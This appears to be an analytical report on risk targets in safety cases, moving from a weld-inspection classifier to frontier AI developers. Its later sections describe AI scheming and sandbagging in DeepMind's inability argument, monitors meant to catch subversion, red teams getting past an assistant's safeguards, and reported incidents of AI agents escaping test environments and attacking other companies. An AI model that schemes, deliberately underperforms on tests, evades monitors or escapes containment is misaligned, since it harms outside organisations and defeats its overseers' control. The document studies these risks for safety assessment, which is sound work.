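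Di Francesco and colleagues calculate the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit on the value of real tests because real tests leave some doubt. For sound welds it is about zero, because better knowledge of the error rates wouldn't change the choice of the hybrid. It is highest for welds with lack of penetration, where they conclude that further verification is worth at most £5,107 for 100 radiographs.

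On present knowledge, the company would choose manual inspection for these welds. Recalculating from the paper's inputs gives about a 20% chance that the classifier misses so few defects that automation would be cheaper, and an average saving in that case of about £170 per radiograph. Multiplying the two gives an expected saving of about £33 per radiograph, or £3,300 per hundred. The published £5,107 appears to also include the benefit of knowing in advance how much a failure would cost, which no test of the classifier could reveal.

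The value grows with the size of the project, but so does the amount of testing needed to change the decision. Under the published assumptions, the company would automate inspection for lack of penetration after about 271 test images without a miss, 211 more than it has. If labelling each image costs as much as a manual reading, the extra images would cost about £74,000. A company that already inspects its welds manually could avoid most of that cost by running the classifier alongside its inspectors and comparing the results.

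### How wrong could the inputs be?

The next table gives break-even points calculated from Di Francesco and colleagues' inputs, since their paper doesn't publish these points. The third column shows how far the failure cost would have to be overstated for automation to be cheaper than a perfect inspector. The last column shows how often a real inspector would have to miss the defect for automation to be cheaper at the published failure cost.

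| Defect | Classifier's estimated miss rate | Overstatement of failure cost that reverses the result | Inspector's miss rate that reverses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 4.4% | 6.3 times | 3.8% |
| Porosity | 16% | 5.5 times | 14% |
| Lack of penetration | 1.6% | 4.1 times | 1.2% |

The sixfold margin for cracks depends on how the cost table treats missed cracks. It assigns half the failure cost to each one, with no separate probability that the crack causes a failure. If £48,750 is the cost of an actual failure, and fewer than about one in six missed cracks leads to one, automation is cheaper. The company therefore needs a hazard model of the structure, supported by evidence about how unrepaired cracks behave in service, which testing the classifier can't provide.

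The inspector's miss rate is an even weaker point. Manual reading costs £350 more than automation, so it is worth the money only if the inspector misses clearly fewer cracks than the classifier. An inspector who misses more than 3.8% isn't worth the extra cost. Di Francesco and colleagues mention that human performance varies with flaw size and working conditions, and say their method can include realistic error rates, but they don't try any.

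An imperfect inspector also makes the hybrid worse. If the inspector wrongly clears 3.8% of the cracks that the classifier flags, the hybrid misses about 8% of all cracks, nearly twice as many as either the classifier or the inspector would miss alone.

For lack of penetration, the choice between automated and manual inspection depends mainly on the prior. The classifier missed none of the 60 test images, so the estimated 1.6% miss rate comes entirely from the one imaginary miss that the prior adds. It accounts for about £1,523 of the £4,500 expected cost of automation. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 instead of 1, the estimated miss rate falls to 0.17% and the expected cost of automation falls to about £3,159, which is less than the £3,350 for manual inspection. Manual inspection is still cheaper at 0.5, another common choice, and automation becomes cheaper only below about 0.22.

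None of these parameters is obviously right, and 60 images are too few to show which method is better. By the 3/p rule, 60 images without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%. Automation beats a perfect inspector only if the classifier misses fewer than about 0.37% of these defects, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 810 images without a miss. A reviewer should therefore treat the choice of method for this defect as undecided.

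Di Francesco and colleagues also map which pixels most influenced the classifier's label for one radiograph with lack of penetration. These pixels lie along the dark line where weld metal is missing. They then alter the image step by step until the classifier labels it as sound, and the changes fall in the same region. This is some evidence that the classifier responds to the defect rather than to something like a mark on the film, but it comes from a single image that the classifier got right. Applying the same analysis to the two cracks it missed would be more informative.

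### Is the remaining risk ALARP?

Di Francesco and colleagues propose using value-of-information analysis to identify when risk has become ALARP, which they take to be when further verification would cost more than the benefit it brings. This test is weaker than the legal one, which requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Their test would not require a measure that costs twice what it is worth, but HSE might.

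A more basic problem with the £5,107 is that it isn't a safety benefit. For welds with lack of penetration, the company starts with an inspector who misses nothing. Further testing could only lead it to replace the inspector with the classifier, which saves the inspection fee but may let some defects through. If the company doesn't pay for the test, the risk stays the same. Testing does have safety value if the company already intends to use the classifier and a bad result would make it go back to manual inspection.

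A more relevant ALARP question is whether a company that prefers the hybrid should have to keep manual inspection. Suppose 95% of its welds are sound and the three types of defect are equally common. For every 1,000 welds, the hybrid leaves about four defects in place, most of them porosity, with an expected failure cost of about £88,000. A perfect inspector would find all four, but manual inspection would cost about £299,000 more, excluding failure costs. This extra cost is 3.4 times the benefit, so whether the company should have to keep manual inspection depends on the disproportion factor.

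| Weight given to failure costs | Share of sound welds above which the company could refuse manual inspection |
|---|---|
| 1 (no disproportion) | 84% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

Applying the factor to the whole failure cost is a simplification. HSE applies it to safety benefits, such as deaths and injuries prevented, and treats avoided damage to the plant as a saving on the cost of the measure. Di Francesco and colleagues give only a single sum of money, so a reviewer can't separate the two. The sum is also too small to include much for deaths. In their distribution, the chance that a rupture costs as much as £1.34 million, HSE's 2003 value for preventing one death, is about one in a billion. If one rupture in ten killed one person (an invented figure), at £2 million per death and a factor of 10, the threshold would be about 97%, even if the factor applied only to the deaths.

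HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis isn't an ALARP case on its own. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't usually accept less protection than current good practice provides, according to its guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. So if qualified inspectors normally read every radiograph for a type of structure, a company might have to keep them no matter how many welds are sound. HSE's withdrawn note *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* allowed companies to relax existing controls only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than people had thought. A measured inspector miss rate well above the classifier's might count as such evidence.

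Under the same note, companies were expected to adopt new technology unless they could clearly demonstrate gross disproportion, so a company could also come under pressure to use the classifier, most obviously as a second reader. Di Francesco and colleagues only compare manual inspection with methods that use the inspector less, and a second reader would add nothing if the inspector were perfect. But if an inspector misses 3.8% of cracks and the classifier misses 4.4%, and their misses are independent, both would miss only about one crack in 600. The misses probably aren't independent, since a faint crack is hard for either to detect, but even a much smaller gain might justify the low cost of running the classifier.

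A better hybrid would request an inspection whenever perfect information about a weld would be worth more than the inspection costs, a rule described in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022). At the published prices, an inspector should check any apparently sound weld with more than about a 0.7% chance of a crack or a 0.4% chance of lack of penetration. This would direct the inspector to possible misses, which the published hybrid ignores. The rule works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and it wouldn't catch a crack that the classifier confidently labels as sound.

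The analysis also leaves out a possible benefit of automation. The rules for some storage tanks require radiographs of as few as 1% of welds. If cheap classification let a company examine ten times as many welds, the company might find more defects than a perfect inspector would in the smaller sample, although the additional radiographs would also cost money.

The paper is a proposal by researchers and doesn't set HSE policy. HSE says the ordinary duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable applies to AI in the workplace, and plans to publish new guidance on this in 2026/27.

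### What a reviewer could accept

On this evidence, a reviewer could accept three claims:

- On images like those in the test, the classifier labels roughly 4% of cracked welds and 16% of porous welds as sound.
- For cracked welds, a near-perfect inspector has a lower expected cost than the classifier alone, unless the failure cost is overstated more than about sixfold.
- The inspector in the published hybrid reduces the cost of false alarms but finds none of the defects that the classifier misses.

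Several other claims need more evidence before the company could put them in a safety case:

- *The classifier will perform as well on the company's own radiographs.* The company should test it on a fresh sample from the project, and again after any retraining or change of equipment.
- *Human inspectors miss fewer cracks than the classifier.* Inspectors should read images with known defects, without being told which they are. Showing with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 3.8% would take about 80 images of cracks without a miss, more than the 64 in the test set.
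- *The classifier finds lack of penetration reliably enough to replace an inspector.* This needs the 810 images, or a good engineering reason to expect a miss rate well below 1 in 64.
- *A missed defect costs as much as the table assumes.* The company needs records or structural analysis showing how often unrepaired defects cause failures, and how often those failures injure or kill people.
- *Enough welds are sound for the hybrid to be the best choice.* Defect rates from comparable projects would help, especially if they are close to the threshold.
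- *The residual risk is ALARP.* The company would have to count harm to people separately, justify a disproportion factor, and explain why it rejected the second reader and the better hybrid.

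## Do frontier AI developers' safety cases argue this way?

Mostly they don't. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, publish test results, thresholds for dangerous abilities and descriptions of their safeguards. They rarely say how much harm they expect or how much they would accept. Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit safety argument, but outside reviewers found no numerical risk target or estimate of residual risk in it. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its training runs in autumn 2026 but says it is still working towards full safety cases.

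### An argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

An AI system schemes if it secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it lacks the necessary abilities. They don't try to prove that its aims are good, which would be harder to test.

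According to DeepMind, an AI system would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Stealth means getting past the people and software that oversee the system, and DeepMind thinks the system would have to do this as well as the most skilled humans. Situational awareness means that the system understands what it is, where it is running and who is watching. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the system lacked at least one of the two abilities.

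This is a small hazard model without numbers. In a fault tree, severe harm would be the output of an AND gate, and the two abilities would be its inputs. Suppose an assessor thinks each set of tests has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of having missed the ability it was meant to detect. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the system has both abilities is 1%. If one cause could make both sets of tests miss, that chance could be as high as 10%.

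Sandbagging, in which an AI system recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it, is an obvious candidate for such a cause. It requires some situational awareness, so if the tests of awareness are wrong, the tests of stealth become doubtful too.

### What the external reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and checking safety cases. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

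Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody just adopted a colleague's view. The team then made its own list of routes to severe harm, looked for counter-examples, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. It also compared DeepMind's paper with what engineers in other industries would supply.

| What safety engineers expect | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
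| A definition of the harm | "Severe harm", with no threshold |
| A description of the system and its setting | Unclear whether the claim covers the AI system alone or also its tools, and whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| A hazard analysis | Three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions), described informally and with no argument that the list is complete |
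| A risk target | None |
| A criticality class, which sets how rigorous the evidence must be | None |
| An estimate of residual risk | None, although DeepMind lists several doubts about its own argument |
| A period of validity | Successors within four months, with no measurable criteria |

Without a target or a criticality class, the reviewers could not tell how good the evidence had to be. They made their own assessment using a car-industry scheme that combines the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour. They also had to define severe harm themselves, and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

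How long a safety case stays valid is a particular problem for an argument from inability. A company that sells AI systems wants them to plan well and understand their surroundings, and these abilities also help a system to scheme. DeepMind's safety case therefore relies on its systems lacking some of the abilities that the company is working to add.

The most serious finding concerns the AND gate. DeepMind reasons that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that the same is true of an AI system under similar oversight. Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading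 firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example. The CrowdStrike outage was also an accident, whereas DeepMind's paper is mainly about deliberate harm by a system. But if a destructive change can pass ordinary checks when nobody is trying to disguise it, a system trying to cause harm might need only modest stealth. DeepMind's hazard model would then have a structural error that more tests of top-level stealth would not reveal.

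The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if DeepMind's claim $C$ were true than if it were false. For evidence $E$, this is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

If the ratio is 2, for example, an assessor who was 50% confident beforehand should be 67% confident afterwards. The reviewers decided against publishing such ratios because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they reported "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tasks like DeepMind's, and "weak" support for the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacks the same abilities in real use.

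One objection in the counter-cases is that DeepMind relies entirely on tests of the finished system. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also want evidence about how the organisation built the product. An ALARP demonstration would use that evidence, but an inability argument leaves it out. DeepMind argues that Gemini could not cause severe harm, which does not show that the company took every reasonable precaution in case it could.

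The review applies the demanding standard of a deployment decision, although the reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case for that purpose or published it as research. Some of their complaints concern the format of the argument, which matters less than the missing target. They praise DeepMind for publishing the case at all and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. The review's main text records no objection from DeepMind to the findings.

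### What OpenAI requires before it trains a system

OpenAI's documents from 2026 are mostly about procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, an AI system practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, often while using real software tools, so it can do damage before any customer can use it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

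The documentation has to cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how OpenAI contains the system and how it monitors what the system does. Somebody from outside the training team then writes a dissent report, according to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. This person looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the team has to reply. The case goes next to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

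The dissent report resembles the counter-cases that Bloomfield and others recommend, and the automatic pause doesn't depend on any risk estimate being right. But while these rules determine who can stop a run and when, they set no limit on a run's expected harm. Two leaders with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the guidelines' headings, including "Residual risk completeness", and worries about the habit of enumerating risks one by one. He thinks the list would be a big improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts that it would amount to a safety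 case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A system has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to harm. It also has teams of its strongest AI systems try to break out of the training environment.

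Some of this could support a numerical claim. For example, OpenAI can stop an AI system's further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI could test that figure repeatedly. The time before a person or monitor gives the command is harder to estimate, and a stop within 35 seconds prevents little if the system has already been doing damage for a day.

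### Half of a risk target

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes closest to setting a risk target. OpenAI published it in May to explain how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU. The framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and says OpenAI will not deploy a system whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from biological and other weapons, and from loss of control over an AI system. The framework's sections on risk include neither those estimates nor the probability of severe harm that OpenAI would accept.

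HSE's limit for major industrial sites combines a number of deaths with a frequency, once in 5,000 years. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses almost the same number of deaths but gives no frequency. A one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance therefore both count as a risk of severe harm, and the framework leaves the decision about which system goes ahead to a "holistic judgment".

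Most of the detail is in the tiers, which describe what an AI system can do. In the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, a system gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a strength because it keeps the baseline from rising with each release. However, a tier describes only one factor in a hazard model and doesn't include how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

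OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older framework that the company treats as the foundation for its most serious risks, has a test that sounds like ALARP. The company does not deploy a highly capable system until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A regulator applying ALARP would ask which further safeguards the company considered, what they cost and why it rejected them, but the word "sufficiently" leaves those questions open. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026, so the test may change.

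### Pathways that nobody had modelled

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes about a dozen incidents involving OpenAI's systems and similar disclosures by Google, Meta and Anthropic. In September, another OpenAI system got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable systems for 11 days.

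In these incidents no user asked for anything harmful, and the systems were still in testing or training. The hazard model in the assistant example would not have covered them, because its event tree starts with a user's attempt at misuse. Calculating the risk of misuse more precisely would not have revealed them. An attack on an outside company during a test also doesn't fit DeepMind's three threats very well, since those concern sabotage of the developer's own code, research and decisions.

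The pathway was at least partly foreseeable. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest systems properly during tests, according to DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. If the account is right, at least part of the problem was that nobody was required to answer the warning. Under the September guidelines, a dissent report would take the same warning to people with a veto, and the training team would have to respond to it.

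Outsiders could also look for missing pathways. In November OpenAI gave staff from four organisations access as "embedded assessors". One of the organisations, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward AI systems for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that no system has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

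The last two claims depend on each other in a way that a developer could quantify. Suppose monitors find no attempt at subversion in three million internal sessions (an invented figure, like the detection rates below). If $d$ is the share of attempts that the monitors would detect, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of about

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000{,}000 \times d}$$

attempts per session at 95% confidence. This is one in a million if the monitors catch everything, but one in 10,000 if they catch only 1%. Even the first figure assumes that the sessions are independent, which is doubtful when the same AI system runs in all of them.

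It is less certain whether the assessors will see enough to find new pathways. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

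### Grades in words

Anthropic states its conclusions about risk as verbal ratings. Its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic based this rating on arguments that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it would struggle to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed, and that Anthropic was monitoring some of the model's work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed this report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6, and had closer contact with Anthropic than DeepMind's reviewers had with DeepMind.

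A verbal grade reflects how little anyone knows, and the reasoning behind it can be as careful as any calculation. But readers can't add grades together. If "very low" covers everything from one in a million to one in a thousand, the combined risk from ten hazards with that grade could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100. When a developer moves a hazard from "very low" to "low", readers also can't tell whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. The system may even be no more dangerous than its predecessor, if the assessors changed the grade because an incident showed that the earlier one was too optimistic.

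A developer could keep the verbal grades and fix most of this by publishing the range of probabilities each word stands for. It could then say what evidence would move a hazard into the next range.

### From red-teaming to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how a developer could use tests of its safeguards to estimate harm. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to get past an AI assistant's safeguards and measures how much effort it takes. The developer then puts this measurement into an "uplift model", a hazard model that estimates how much the extra effort discourages misuse. The developer can update the estimate during deployment, for example when somebody finds an easier way around the safeguards.

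Measuring effort is better than counting successful attempts, because if a barrier takes 30 hours to overcome, every attacker has to spend that time at least once. However, testers can measure only the barrier, so experts have to judge how many people would try, how long they would persist and what they would do with the help.

The assistant example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 100 people a year try to misuse the assistant, that the red team needs 30 hours to get past the safeguards, and that anyone who persists that long succeeds. As before, 1% of successes lead to harm and each harmful event kills five people (all these figures are invented). The company doesn't know how quickly people give up. If half of those still trying drop out every $h$ hours, the estimate is

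$$100 \times 2^{-30/h} \times 0.01 \times 5 = 5 \times 2^{-30/h}$$

deaths a year.

| Time in which half of those still trying give up | Share who persist for 30 hours | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.6% | 0.08 |
| 10 hours | 12.5% | 0.6 |
| 20 hours | 35% | 1.8 |

The red team's result is the same in every row, yet the estimate varies more than twentyfold. The company meets its target of 0.3 deaths only if $h$ is below about 7.4 hours. A better red team could establish whether the barrier is really 30 hours or only 20, but it could not measure $h$. The attackers who matter most are also the least typical, and a few who never give up would not fit the smooth curve that the formula assumes.

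A developer that uses this method should publish the break-even value along with the estimate. Critics could then argue about whether attackers persist for longer than 7.4 hours, which is much more useful than arguing about whether the safeguards are "strong".

Stephen Barrett, who led the DeepMind review, had earlier worked with other colleagues on measuring confidence in a safety argument. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025) estimates confidence in each part of an argument that an AI system could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. For the estimates, they used AI systems to simulate a panel of experts who revise their views after seeing one another's reasons. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. Simulated experts have the same weakness here as in SaferAI's cyber study, where they agreed with one another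 more than people did.

### Numbers that don't measure harm

A safety case can contain a numerical threshold and still have no risk target. Suppose a developer uses a template to give its AI system a residual risk score of 0.18, compares this with a threshold of 0.25 and concludes that the risk is acceptable. Neither number has a unit, so the 0.18 could be a probability of catastrophe, which would be far too high, or an average of marks on a checklist, which might correspond to almost any level of risk.

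Even the margin between the two numbers is meaningless, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The score is 28% below the threshold. If the developer squared both numbers, every system would pass or fail as before, but the score would be 48% below the threshold. If it took square roots, the score would be 15% below. A sensitivity analysis would therefore give different results for the same evidence on different scales. An average can also hide a hazard that exceeds the threshold. Four hazards that score 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.57 average 0.18, although the last is more than twice the threshold.

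Such a score can't support an ALARP decision either. To reject a safeguard because of its cost, the developer has to say how much harm it would prevent, and a 0.03 drop in the score doesn't measure that.

OpenAI has proposed a threshold that at least has a clear definition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a system's behaviour, and they would measure progress partly by perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that an AI system gave to each piece of text that actually came next, over $N$ pieces,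 then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a system predicts text. A system that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. Different developers can measure perplexity on the same text and compare the results, which they can't do with holistic judgements. But nobody has a formula that converts this ability into expected deaths. Developers could use perplexity as a trigger for producing a new safety case, though the safety case would still need its own target.

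Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers also judge risk mainly by what their AI systems can do. They sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must state in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the system has not yet reached. It may add estimates of risk. It must also include a safety margin to allow for abilities discovered later, weak tests and safeguards that people get around. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must take further measures before going ahead.

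The Code sets neither a probability of harm nor the size of the margin, so each developer chooses its own. OpenAI, for example, applies a margin by treating a system as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. This resembles the nuclear analysts' test of assuming that an uncertain event is certain. It protects against mistakes about what the system can do, but not against mistakes about the safeguards, on which the safety case then depends entirely.

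### Are numerical targets premature?

People who think so have good reasons. SaferAI advises against using its own damage estimates for decisions, and DeepMind's reviewers criticised the lack of a numerical target but would not put numbers on the strength of the evidence. A developer that has to report a figure below a limit will probably find one, because so many of the inputs are the developer's own guesses. A precise number may persuade an executive or a regulator who would have questioned a vague sentence. The numbers may be useless for the worst catastrophes anyway, as they are in the cost test that Feakins and colleagues hoped would deal with existential risk.

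Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, argue that without a numerical target nobody can determine what quality of evidence would be enough. In their review, they judged some of DeepMind's evidence to be weak, but weak evidence might be adequate for a small risk and inadequate for a large one, and DeepMind had not said how large the risk was. Leaving out the number also doesn't avoid the judgement, because a company that releases an AI system has accepted some probability of severe harm even if it hasn't stated one.

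Much of this disagreement goes away if developers separate setting a target from claiming to meet it. The first objection, that nobody can estimate the risk accurately, applies only to claiming to meet the target. HSE could set its limit for industrial accidents without knowing how often any particular plant would explode. Similarly, OpenAI could state what yearly probability of an incident with more than 50 deaths it would tolerate, and admit that it can't yet prove its systems are below that limit. Outsiders could then argue about whether the limit is right and ask what OpenAI is doing to show that its systems meet it.

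A developer has commercial reasons not to publish a limit that it can't show it meets. Critics, and perhaps lawyers, could use the limit against it, and a cautious company may fall behind one that publishes nothing. OpenAI made a similar point about its pause in September, when it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. These pressures are a reason for regulators or an industry body to set the target for every developer at once, but they don't make a target premature.

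Developers could start with risks they can count, such as an AI system escaping its test environment. Escape attempts are now frequent enough to record, and a limit on the rate of successful escapes would not require an estimate of deaths. A company could use the 3/p rule to show whether it met that limit, at least for the kinds of escape its monitors can recognise. It would still need a hazard model to estimate the harm an escape would cause.
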